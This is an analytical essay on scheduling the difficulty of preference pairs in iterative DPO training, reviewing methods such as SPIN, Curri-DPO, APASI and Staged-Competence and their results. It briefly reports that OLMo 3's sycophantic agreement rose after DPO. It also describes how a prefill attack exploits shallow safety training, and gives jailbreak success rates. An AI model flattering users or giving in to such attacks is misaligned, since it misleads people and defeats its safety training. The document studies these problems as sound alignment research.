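# Scheduling Difficulty in Iterative Preference Training: Do Harder Self-Generated Negatives Make Alignment More Robust?

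## How iterative preference training works and what makes a pair hard

Iterative preference training changes how a language model behaves after it has learned to predict text and follow instructions. It uses preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two responses, with the better response marked chosen and the other marked rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Developers repeat this over several rounds, and the model in training usually writes some or all of the responses. A rejected response written by the model itself, or by an earlier version of it, is called a self-generated negative.

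As the model improves, its rejected responses improve too and become harder to tell apart from the preferred ones. Some researchers want to make pairs harder on purpose, hoping that a model trained on subtle faults will keep avoiding them on unfamiliar prompts, under attack and after further training. Others think the hardest pairs are harmful. Following the dispute requires some arithmetic, because "hard" has several meanings in this literature and the standard loss function treats them differently.

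### The DPO loss and its weight

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to human comparisons of responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, is still used. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage for models of 8 and 32 billion parameters.

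The derivation is short. RLHF maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a frozen reference model, which is normally the model as it stood before preference training. The best possible policy under that objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and renormalises. Solving for the reward gives β times the log of the policy's probability over the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The usual model of human comparisons, Bradley–Terry, needs only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is the implicit margin, where π is the model in training and π_ref the reference model:

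m = β · [ log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) ]

The loss on a pair is −log σ(m), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Each training step moves the model in the direction that raises log π(chosen) and lowers log π(rejected), scaled by a weight of β · σ(−m).

| Implicit margin m | State of the pair | σ(−m) | Weight if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | The model favours the rejected response more than the reference model does | 0.88 | 0.088 |
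| 0 | No change from the reference model | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 2 | The model favours the chosen response more than the reference model does | 0.12 | 0.012 |

A pair that training has moved in the wrong direction therefore gets about seven times the weight of one it has moved well in the right direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

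How far the model must move to reach a given margin depends on β, which varies widely between experiments. The LLM-jp-4 developers set β to 0.5, so a margin of 2 requires a shift of 4 in the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. The same margin requires a shift of 20 at β = 0.1 and 200 at β = 0.01, a value that also appears in this literature. Shifts this large are possible because they are summed over all the tokens of a response. Margins from experiments with different values of β are therefore not directly comparable.

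### The training loop, with SPIN as the example

In its simplest form DPO runs once over a fixed dataset. The iterative version puts it in a loop:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Rank them, and keep one as chosen and one as rejected.
3. Train on the resulting pairs.
4. Make the newly trained model the reference model, and go back to step 1.

The ranking can come from people, another language model or a reward model. Fu and Xue (2026) use a reward model over three rounds in *TPMM-DPO*. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) gets the ranking from the trained model itself, since β log(π/π_ref) can score any response.

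The number of responses sampled per prompt is small. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses five for training, *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses six, and *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) uses eight. All three pair the best response with the worst, which gives the widest gap available in the sample, so the usual recipe tends to produce easy pairs even without a deliberate schedule.

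Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), described in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), drops the ranking step. It starts with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, meaning training to imitate a dataset of good responses, and reuses that dataset. In each round, the current model writes a new response to every prompt. The dataset's response counts as chosen and the model's as rejected. The next model trains on these pairs with what is in effect the DPO loss (the strength parameter is λ instead of β), using the previous model as reference, and then writes the next round's negatives.

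One of their examples is a question about how commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's response says it has no current data and mentions buses, trains and taxis. The model's first attempt gives exact, probably invented, percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. After one round of training, the model gives a qualitative summary instead. A summary like that would serve as a negative in the next round, and it is plainly harder to tell from the dataset's response than the percentages were.

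So difficulty rises in SPIN without an explicit schedule, because the model that generates the negatives keeps improving. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that training can no longer improve the model once its responses follow the same distribution as the dataset's, and in their experiments the gain did shrink with each round. They used 50,000 prompts in the first round, but from the second round on they combined the new negatives with those from the previous round, for 100,000 pairs, so half of each later round was older and presumably easier material. The target responses, which the paper treats as human writing, came from UltraChat, a corpus of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. Training can bring a model closer to the standard of those dialogues but gives it no incentive to exceed it.

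Some pipelines work differently. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the preference pairs for the open model OLMo 3 took their chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and their rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The weaker model does not improve, so pairs of this kind can only get easier as training goes on.

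### What replacing the reference model does to difficulty

Because of step 4 of the loop, the model and its reference are identical at the start of each round. The ratio π/π_ref is then 1 for every response and both logarithms are 0, so every pair has m = 0 and a weight of β/2. A pair that ended the last round at m = −2 starts the next one with the same margin and weight as a pair that ended it at m = 2. The DPO weight responds to a pair's difficulty only if that difficulty shows up within the current round.

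Gorbatovski and colleagues regard this as a useful reset. As margins grow, the loss surface flattens because its curvature contains the factor σ(m)σ(−m), which is 0.25 at m = 0, about 0.10 at m = 2 and below 0.02 at m = 4. Copying the model into the reference restores the curvature. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which trains models that read images as well as text, makes a similar case for staged difficulty. In late stages, the original reference model might almost never produce the chosen responses, and margins against it can then become so large that the gradient vanishes.

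Pan and colleagues see these near-uniform weights as wasteful because they make no use of differences between pairs. They train the original model once, then train it again from the start with the result of the first run as the reference model. The margins then no longer start at 0. On a pair that the first run learned, the original model favours the preferred response less than the reference does, so m is negative and the weight exceeds β/2. On a pair that the first run got wrong, the weight falls below β/2. Their choice of reference model therefore weights pairs by difficulty, giving easy pairs more weight.

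Pairs with equal weights can still produce different updates, because the weight multiplies the difference between the two responses' gradients, and that difference varies in size and direction from pair to pair. The effects of earlier rounds can also remain in the model after the reset. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) compares loops that continue from the last round's model with loops that restart from the initial model every time. Margins start at 0 in both designs, but personality traits could build up over rounds in the first and did not in the second. Fu and Xue also worry that a model that has learned from wrong labels will pass the error on when it becomes the reference for the next round.

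### Three meanings of "hard"

A pair may be hard because its two responses are nearly equal in quality. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by the gap between the ratings that language models gave the two responses. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 prompts used in much of this research, about half the pairs have a gap below one point. Near-equal pairs are also the most likely to be mislabeled because, as *AIPO* (2024) notes, a reward model has trouble ranking similar responses.

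A prompt may be hard because the model answers it badly. Xiao and colleagues estimate this by sampling ten responses and averaging their reward-model scores, with a low average meaning a hard prompt. This average is a weak guide to the difficulty of the resulting pair. The pair can be easy even when the question is difficult, since one of five poor responses may be far worse than the rest, while five good responses to a simple question will probably yield a near-tie.

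Finally, the model may rank the pair wrongly. This can mean that the implicit margin m is negative or that the model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, and the two are not equivalent. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves how they relate. Suppose the reference model prefers the rejected response by c, the log of the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the chosen one's. Then the trained model ranks the pair correctly by probability only once the loss falls to −log σ(βc), which means m must reach βc. With β = 0.1 and c = 20, the margin has to climb to 2 and the loss has to drop from 0.69 to 0.13. By that point the pair's weight has fallen to 0.12β, so training has only a weak effect on the pair just when its ranking is about to flip.

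In practice, the ranking seldom flips. Training the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on a fixed dataset of human comparisons had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. Some of these errors reflect length, because a longer response has a lower total probability and chosen responses tend to be longer. Replacing the reference model should help. If a round takes the pair above to m = 1, c falls from 20 to 10, and the next round needs a margin of only 1 to flip the ranking, starting again from a weight of 0.5β.

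The Southampton question shows that a pair can be easy in one of these senses and hard in another. The prompt is easy, and one response is much better than the other. But the rejected response was sampled from the model itself, so the model assigns it a fairly high probability and may well rank the pair wrongly.

Published difficulty scores mix these senses. Pang and colleagues list prompt length, attention scores, perplexity, reward-model margins, validation loss and the distance between the embeddings of the two responses as measures that others have used or could use. A finding about "hard examples" means little unless we know which score the experimenters used.

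### Ordering, selecting and generating

Researchers can use a difficulty score to order, select or generate training examples. Ordering keeps every example and changes when the model trains on it. Pang and colleagues, for example, sort their pairs from large rating gap to small. Selecting changes which examples the model trains on. Only generating new examples can produce a pair harder than any in the original pool.

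The sharpest disagreement is over which pairs to select. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, rank the pairs in UltraFeedback by validation loss, the DPO loss under models trained on the other half of the data, and discard the half with the highest values. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep only the tenth of the data with the smallest implicit margins. Validation loss is −log σ(m), so a high loss means a small margin, and Gao and colleagues appear to discard the kind of pairs that Qi and colleagues keep. Their measurements differ mainly in which model they use to compute the margin. Gao and colleagues use the starting model trained on other pairs, while Qi and colleagues typically use a separate, already aligned model. Both worked with fixed datasets, so neither result directly concerns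 self-generated negatives.

Generated pairs also go stale. *TELLER* (2026), a method for linking table cells to the entities they name, starts from the observation that a fixed set of pairs records the errors of the model that produced it. It therefore rebuilds the set every round, replacing errors the model has stopped making with errors it still makes. Generation and selection can also be combined. In *G-Zero* (2026), the model answers a question once with a hint and once without. The hinted answer becomes the chosen response and the unhinted answer becomes the rejected one. A filter then keeps pairs in which the two are relatively close.

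A curriculum is a rule that decides which difficulty of example to use at which point in training. If discarding hard pairs produces a better model, that does not show that easy-to-hard ordering works, though people often use the same name for both methods.

### Absolute and relative difficulty

An item's difficulty can be absolute, meaning a fixed property of the item, or relative to what the model can currently do, and both kinds seem to be real. Gao and colleagues found that 300 held-out pairs became learnable in much the same order across 40 training runs on four models, which suggests that some pairs are simply harder than others. But in a separate test with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, performance peaked after the easiest 64% of the data for the smallest model and the easiest 81% for the largest. The pattern is similar for prompts. Xiao and colleagues found a rank correlation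 of about 0.68 between two models' difficulty rankings of the same prompts, but the hardest quarter of prompts made training worse for two of their models and did almost no harm to a more capable one.

The simplest form of item response theory, the statistics behind adaptive exams, illustrates the relation between the two. In it, the success rate is p = σ(ability − difficulty), so a model of ability 0 has a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 0. If the model's ability rises to 2, its chance on that item becomes 88%, and the item's difficulty must also rise to 2 to bring the chance back to 50%. So as long as the model keeps improving, holding its success rate constant already requires increasingly hard items in absolute terms.

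So hardly anyone disputes that absolute difficulty should rise in a multi-round run. The open question is whether relative difficulty should rise too, so that the model succeeds less often on its training items as the rounds progress. In the example above, the success rate would fall to 12% on an item of difficulty 4.

On its own, SPIN seems to raise both. Its negatives improve every round, and as they approach the dataset's responses, even the best possible judge has fewer differences to use. When the responses are nearly identical, there may be none. At the limit, any judge succeeds 50% of the time, regardless of ability. Item response theory has no counterpart to this, since a strong enough test taker can always solve the item.

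### Durable and brittle gains

A gain from preference training is durable if it persists under four changes: prompts unlike those in training, attacks absent from training, later rounds of the same loop, and fine-tuning for another purpose. A gain is brittle if it appears on prompts or attacks similar to those in training but disappears under one of these changes. A gain can be durable under one change and brittle under another, so researchers who claim robustness should specify which changes they tested and found the gain to persist under.

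Changing the prompts is the easiest of these tests. Fu and Xue trained on the helpfulness portion of a dataset of dialogues from Anthropic. Their method, which uses a weighted average of all earlier rounds' models as the reference, beat the starting model in 68.4% of comparisons on test prompts from the same source and 58.7% on prompts from UltraFeedback. Since 50% would mean no gain, slightly less than half of the improvement carried over, and the UltraFeedback prompts were still fairly ordinary requests. Most experiments on difficulty test nothing beyond a change of prompts. Pang, Gao, Xiao, Pan and their colleagues all report mainly on AlpacaEval 2 and similar collections of general instructions, which provide little evidence of how models hold up under attacks or later fine-tuning.

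Unwanted effects of preference training can also last. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after its DPO stage, and that the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed.

Researchers disagree about how to set difficulty. Some argue that developers should raise it step by step, because the model soon stops learning from pairs with an obvious answer. Others would match it to the model's current level, where success is neither certain nor hopeless. A third view is that developers should leave out the hardest examples, because these exceed what the model can learn and make it worse. A fourth is that they should be wary of pairs whose two responses are nearly identical, because training on them can lower the probability of the chosen response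 as well as the rejected one, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

Someone who matches difficulty to the model and someone who discards the hardest examples might pick the same pairs in the first round. They would disagree later about whether to bring back the discarded pairs once the model has improved.

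## The case for making preference pairs steadily harder

The case for raising difficulty starts with how soon a model learns to tell a good response from a very bad one. *Just Say What You Want* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that pairs with a large gap in quality help early in training, before the model has learned what people prefer, but contribute little afterward. The model then needs pairs with a narrower gap.

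This alone would be a reason to skip the easy pairs altogether, but Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, give a reason to start with them. A wide gap in quality between two responses gives the model a clearer signal than a narrow one about what separates a better response from a worse one. They therefore expect a model to learn more from narrow gaps if it has trained on wide ones first. Easy-to-hard curricula have a long history in machine learning.

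Under the DPO loss, easy pairs lose their influence only within a round, because each new reference model resets the pairs' gradient weights. Easy pairs therefore keep changing the model in every round, so the argument against them has to be that these later updates are wasted because they mostly push the model further in a direction it has already moved. Whether this is true can't be determined from the algebra alone.

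### Curri-DPO: from the widest gap to the narrowest

Pattnaik and colleagues' method, Curri-DPO, needs a dataset with several rated responses to each prompt. With four responses ranked from R1 (best) to R4 (worst), the model trains first on R1 against R4, then against R3, and finally against R2, so the chosen response stays the same while the rejected one gets better. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference model.

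None of these responses come from the model being trained. UltraFeedback's responses come from a range of other language models and were rated by GPT-4. The second dataset, OpenAssistant, has responses written by volunteers and rated by humans. Pattnaik and colleagues took 5,000 prompts or conversations from each dataset.

Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 7.43 on MT-Bench after being trained this way on UltraFeedback. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10. Training on R1 against R4 alone gave 7.08, and shuffling all three kinds of pair together gave 6.91. The closest pairs, R1 against R2, did worst of the three when used alone, on all four benchmarks and with both datasets. Advocates of a curriculum would expect this because a model that starts with narrow gaps has had no preparation for them, but the same result would be expected if close pairs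 were bad training data.

How much of the gain comes from the order? When Pattnaik and colleagues put the pairs in order but kept the original reference model, Zephyr scored 6.94 on MT-Bench, about the same as the 6.91 for shuffled pairs. The score reached 7.43 only when they also updated the reference. Their other benchmarks, which measure how often GPT-4 prefers the trained model to the starting model, are kinder to ordering:

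| Training on all three kinds of pair (Zephyr, UltraFeedback) | MT-Bench | WizardLM win rate | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, original reference | 6.91 | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| Easy to hard, original reference | 6.94 | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Easy to hard, updated reference | 7.43 | 87.1% | 87.9% |

The table has no row for shuffled pairs with an updated reference, so we can't tell whether updating the reference would have worked just as well without the ordering.

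A reversed run gives somewhat better evidence about the effect of order. Pattnaik and colleagues trained Tulu, a 13-billion-parameter model, from the pairs with the narrowest gap to those with the widest. It scored 6.98 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.05 for the normal order, and its win rate on WizardLM was 70.6%, compared with 76.1%. It also did slightly worse than a model trained only on R1 against R4. The MT-Bench difference is small, but the reversed order did worse on all four benchmarks.

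The result depends on how difficulty is scored. When Pattnaik and colleagues ranked the responses by the reference model's log-probabilities instead of GPT-4's ratings, updating the reference model lowered Zephyr's MT-Bench score from 7.36 to 7.01, though the win rates still rose.

The Curri-DPO paper also re-ran SPIN, the self-play method, on the same 5,000 prompts, with R1 as the chosen response. After three rounds of SPIN, Zephyr scored 7.04, lower than with Curri-DPO. Here, a planned sequence of other models' responses beat the unplanned rise in difficulty that SPIN produces. The comparison isn't clean, because Curri-DPO also uses ratings of the three weaker responses and SPIN doesn't.

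Li and Zhang (2025), in *2D-Curri-DPO*, add prompt difficulty as a second dimension. They sample ten responses to each prompt from the starting model and measure how much the responses vary in perplexity, which is their improbability under another language model. Prompts with more variation count as harder. They sort the data into a three-by-three grid of prompt difficulty and rating gap, and train on the cells in order. The best orders raised both kinds of difficulty together. On Zephyr, the best of these scored 7.71 on MT-Bench, against 7.45 for a curriculum based only on the rating gap and 7.25 for one based only on prompt difficulty.

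Li and Zhang's ablations, which remove one component at a time, show a much larger benefit from ordering than Pattnaik and colleagues' do. With the original reference model kept throughout, the two-dimensional curriculum still scored 7.40, compared with 6.91 for shuffled pairs. If I had to choose between the two papers, I would not rely heavily on this result, because Li and Zhang describe their measure of prompt difficulty in two incompatible ways and label one set of their own reasoning scores "hypothesized".

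### Asking the model for better bad answers

The hardest rejected response Curri-DPO can use is the second-best response in its dataset. Xu and colleagues avoid this limit by having the model write both responses in each pair. For the chosen response, they put a sentence before the prompt asking for a top-notch answer that merits 10 out of 10. For the rejected response, the sentence asks for an answer that merits a lower score. Raising the lower score each round narrows the gap between the two responses, so the schedule only requires changing one number in the instructions.

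Small models judge responses badly, so the method avoids using the model as a judge. When asked to rate responses out of 5, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral gave about 80% of them a 4, so the scores were little help in ranking them. Writing a worse answer on request turned out to be easier for it. According to an independent reward model, higher requested scores produced better responses, and the gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank over the rounds.

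The schedule ran over three rounds, after an initial round of preference training on existing data. The requested score for rejected responses was 3, then 5, then 7 according to the reported experiments, though the description of the method gives 9 for the last round. The comparison run kept the score at 3 throughout. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length:

| Requested score of the rejected response | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
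|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 3 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 23.7% |
| Rising each round | 23.4% | 24.2% | 25.9% |

This is one of the few experiments that directly vary the difficulty of self-generated negatives, and it fits the argument well. Over two more rounds of training, the model kept improving when the gap shrank but barely improved when the gap was held wide. The final difference is a modest 2.2 points, from what appears to be a single run. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so the sampling error on a win rate near 25% is about 1.5 points.

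The comparison also lacks a run with the requested score fixed at 7. If harder negatives are better throughout training, that run would match or beat the rising schedule, and the steady increase itself would add nothing.

### A ladder of negatives from search engines

People who build search engines have dealt with a similar problem for years. They train a retriever, the component that finds candidate documents for a query, to score relevant documents above irrelevant ones. A random document makes a poor negative because almost any retriever can reject it. The retriever learns more from a hard negative, which is a document that looks relevant but isn't.

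Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, carry this over to language models. They arrange possible rejected responses in four steps, from easiest to hardest:

1. a response that has nothing to do with the prompt
2. a response to a different but related prompt
3. a wrong response to the right prompt, sampled at high temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random
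4. a wrong response to the right prompt, sampled at a lower temperature

The last kind is hardest because sampling at a low temperature produces the errors the model is most likely to make. To test the ladder, Jin and colleagues used iterative DPO to train Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with correct solutions as the chosen responses. Each step up the ladder produced a more accurate model.

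In mathematics, a hard negative is still definitely wrong. An answer that reads well but contains one slip has a different final number from the correct solution, so its label is reliable. Two good replies to an open-ended request can't be checked this way, and the labels become less reliable as the replies get closer in quality. Jin and colleagues tried a different temperature range on general instructions with a Mistral model. Lowering the temperature improved results at first and then worsened them, and they attributed the decline to a loss of variety in the responses.

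Their experiments compare fixed levels of hardness without a schedule. The results support the claim that models learn more from harder negatives but give no reason to start with easier ones. If anything, they suggest starting with the hardest negatives that still work.

### APASI: planting fewer errors each round

The control that Xu and colleagues left out appears in work on vision-language models, which describe images in text. These models often mention objects that are not in the picture. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present APASI, a method that trains a model to avoid such errors using errors the model generates itself.

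The model describes an image, and this description becomes the chosen response. The method creates the rejected response by replacing some of the description's sentences with false ones. Each false sentence mentions an object that is absent from the description but often appears alongside the objects in it, such as a dining table in a room with a couch. The model writes these sentences without access to the image, so it has to rely on which objects usually appear together. The method is more likely to replace later sentences, where such errors tend to occur.

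The share of replaced sentences sets the difficulty, and it falls from 60% in the first round to 40% in the second and 20% in the third. A smaller share makes the pairs harder because the two descriptions differ in fewer places. Lu and colleagues checked this on 1,000 examples and found that the model's probabilities distinguished rejected descriptions from chosen ones less well when the share was smaller.

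They compared this schedule with a constant 60%, a constant 20%, and a rise from 20% to 60%, using MMVet, a test of general visual ability. In a single round, lower rates gave better results, consistent with the search-engine ladder, so the falling schedule began at a disadvantage. It still scored highest after three rounds, with a gain of 3.6% over its own first round, while the other three schedules' scores fluctuated.

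This experiment comes closest of those here to testing the argument for steadily raising difficulty. Its negatives are self-generated, and the falling schedule did better than the constant 20% run, which used hard pairs from the beginning. But Lu and colleagues report the comparison on only one benchmark, MMVet, which doesn't specifically measure hallucination.

More data reduced hallucination more than the schedule did. The starting model, LLaVA-v1.5 with 7 billion parameters, mentioned a non-existent object in 51.0% of its responses on a standard test. The rate was 38.1% after one round at the 20% rate with 23,000 images, 31.7% after three scheduled rounds, and 23.2% after one round at the 20% rate with 130,000 images.

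The negatives also had to be plausible. When Lu and colleagues swapped in only the name of a false object instead of a whole false sentence, the rate stayed at 49.6%, hardly better than with no training. The swapped word often clashed with its surroundings, so the model could reject the description without learning much about images. The model learned less from these pairs even though they differed by fewer words than pairs with a whole false sentence. A schedule that only reduces the visible difference between two responses could have the same problem.

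### Staged-Competence: how it works

None of these experiments says much about robustness. Pattnaik and colleagues did run a small jailbreak test, in which Curri-DPO's responses beat the starting model's 69.0% of the time, compared with 59.4% for ordinary DPO. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, test the matter on a larger scale. Their method, Staged-Competence, has four steps:

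1. **Score each pair once, before training.** The starting model answers the prompt. A small sentence encoder then converts this answer, the chosen response and the rejected response into embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. The score is the answer's cosine similarity to the chosen response minus its similarity to the rejected one. A high score marks an easy pair, because the model already answers much as it should.
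2. **Sort the pairs** from easy to hard and divide them into three equal buckets.
3. **Train on the first bucket with a growing pool.** After a fraction s of the stage, batches come only from the easiest √s of the bucket. Half of the bucket is available after a quarter of the stage, about 71% after half of it, and everything by the end.
4. **Make the trained model the new reference model** and repeat step 3 on the next bucket.

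The square-root schedule in step 3 comes from earlier research on machine translation. It adds harder examples at a slowing rate, which gives the model time to learn from each addition.

The schedule also changes how often each pair appears. If every batch is a uniform sample from the available pool, a pair at position d in the bucket (0 for the easiest, 1 for the hardest) appears about 2(1 − d) times as often as with ordinary shuffling. Over five passes through the data, the easiest pairs appear about ten times each and a pair nine-tenths of the way up appears about once. Step 3 therefore partly amounts to training less on the hardest pairs in each bucket.

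The score in step 1 compares the model's own answer with each of the two responses, not the responses with each other. If the responses were identical, the two similarities would cancel and the score would be 0, in the middle of its range. A very hard pair has a strongly negative score, which requires that the two responses clearly differ and that the model's own answer resembles the bad one. In safety data, then, a hard pair is mostly a request that the model would currently handle badly. Curri-DPO uses "harder" to mean that the two responses are closer in quality, while Staged-Competence uses it to mean further from what the model does now.

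### What Kumar and colleagues tested and found

Kumar and colleagues built their training data from two public collections of human preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe, because annotators had only picked the safer of two. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to keep only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs.

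The starting models were versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safety training other developers had removed. These models gave harmful responses to between 73% and 94% of the test prompts. Kumar and colleagues trained each with five methods and three random seeds. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

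On three out-of-distribution collections of harmful requests (AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI), the share of harmful responses, averaged over tests, models and seeds, fell from 23.5% with standard DPO to 9.9% with Staged-Competence. The average success rate of five jailbreak attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Staged-Competence did better than standard DPO for every combination of model and attack, although the difference was within one standard deviation for LLaMA against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. The models almost never refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

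GPT-4o-mini judged all the responses. On a sample of 200 it agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had missed a harmful response. The true rates of harmful responses are therefore probably somewhat higher for both methods.

Harm categories that each account for less than 5% of training prompts make up 39% of the test prompts. In these rare categories, harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, compared with a fall from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common ones. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the drop is nearly twice as large in percentage points, but the relative drops are almost the same, at about 75% and 73%. The benefit therefore carries over to rare categories, but I see no sign in these numbers that it is especially strong there.

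Safety training often affects only the first few tokens of a response, so an attacker who supplies a harmful opening can get the model to continue. Kumar and colleagues took 200 rejected responses and measured how far training had lowered the log-probability of each token. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with Staged-Competence. This would help explain why the success rate of the prefill attack, which begins the model's response with 20 tokens of harmful text, fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen. They measured only rejected responses, so the reduction could be specific to those responses or part of a general fall in probability that also affects good text.

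In a separate test on Qwen3 models, Staged-Competence produced a lower rate of harmful responses than standard DPO did, by 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion. The gap widens because standard DPO does worse on the larger models, while Staged-Competence stays between 2% and 8%. The trend is less certain than these figures suggest because they come from single runs, and the run at 8 billion parameters averaged 4.0% harmful responses, compared with 13.3% over three seeds in the main experiment. A different developer had removed the safety training from the largest model, so the three models differ in more than size.

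**Amount and quality of data.** With 75% of the training pairs, Staged-Competence matched or beat standard DPO trained on all of them. With 50%, it still did better on LLaMA but worse on Qwen. Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on a noisier dataset of 45,175 pairs. Harmful responses fell from 58.5% to 23.2% for Qwen but only from 72.2% to 65.6% for LLaMA, which is still unsafe.

### Ordering, gradual sampling and reference updates

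Kumar and colleagues' other three methods each use part of the recipe. Averaging their results over the three out-of-distribution tests gives these rates of harmful responses:

| Method | Order of the pairs | Reference updates | LLaMA | Qwen | Yi | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Shuffled | No | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | No | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
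| Sqrt-Competence | Growing pool | No | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Three buckets, each shuffled | Yes | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Staged-Competence | Three buckets, each with a growing pool | Yes | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

Sorting the pairs lowers the mean by about 4 points. Nothing else differs from standard DPO, so this result isolates the effect of ordering better than Pattnaik and colleagues' result does. Other researchers have found no gain from easy-to-hard ordering, so the result may not hold for other data.

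The growing pool seems to matter most. Using it in place of plain sorting lowers the mean by another 5 points, and adding it to Curri-DPO's buckets lowers the mean by 9. Most of this comes from Qwen; on LLaMA, plain sorting did slightly better than the growing pool. The growing pool is also the component that reduces training on hard pairs. In Sqrt-Competence, which applies it to the whole dataset at once, the hardest tenth of the pairs gets about half a pass on average, compared with five in standard DPO. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training less on hard pairs rather than from training on them later. Shuffling the pairs while keeping the same frequencies would separate the two explanations.

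Reference updates are harder to assess because this experiment, like Pattnaik and colleagues', includes no method that combines shuffled pairs with an updated reference. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* does include that combination, for a vision-language model and a fixed dataset. The share of responses with hallucinated objects was 9.0% with neither sorting nor updates, 9.0% with updates alone, 9.7% with sorting alone and 7.0% with both. Only using both gave a lower rate than using neither, but the test has 300 items, so the counts were 27, 27, 29 and 21 responses, and a difference of six could easily be chance. In a second test, of 96 questions, the number of hallucinated answers fell more gradually, with 40, 38, 36 and 31 in the same order.

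The same researchers also trained a model in reverse, from hard to easy. Its hallucination rate rose from 10.0% after the first stage to 12.3% after the last, whereas the rate under the normal order fell from 8.3% to 7.0%. Hard-to-easy training also did worse in the reversed runs of Curri-DPO and APASI. These three experiments are reasonable evidence against the reverse order, and weaker evidence that easy-to-hard is better than no order.

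### Better ordering or stronger optimisation

Staged-Competence may also do well because it changes the model more. On test pairs, the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses grew to about 2.5 times the gap under standard DPO. Yet the share of pairs the model ranked correctly rose by only 1 to 3 points. Curri-DPO ranked more pairs correctly than Staged-Competence on two of the three models and still gave far more harmful responses, so ranking accuracy does not reliably indicate robustness here.

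Kumar and colleagues take the wider gap as a sign that the model separates safe from unsafe responses more confidently. But updating the reference would widen the gap anyway, because each update resets the penalty for drift to zero. In the idealised case where three stages all reward the same behaviour, the final model matches what a single stage would produce with one-third the β. Kumar and colleagues kept β at 0.1 for every method, which held standard DPO closer to its starting model.

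Some of the results look like effects of heavier training. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than with standard DPO. Each stage for Yi also had to be shortened from five passes to four, because five led to over-optimisation and slightly worse responses. Reference updates can't be the whole explanation, since Curri-DPO has the same number of them and Sqrt-Competence has none, yet Sqrt-Competence did much better. Still, there is no comparison with the obvious control, which is standard DPO with a smaller β or a longer run, stopped once it reaches the same gap.

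It is also unclear how far the result applies to the models developers release. When Kumar and colleagues started from the ordinary versions, with safety training intact, standard DPO already left very few harmful responses to remove. The largest improvement was from 6.7% to 3.8%. They did not test full fine-tuning, which can overwrite more of a model's earlier behaviour than LoRA.

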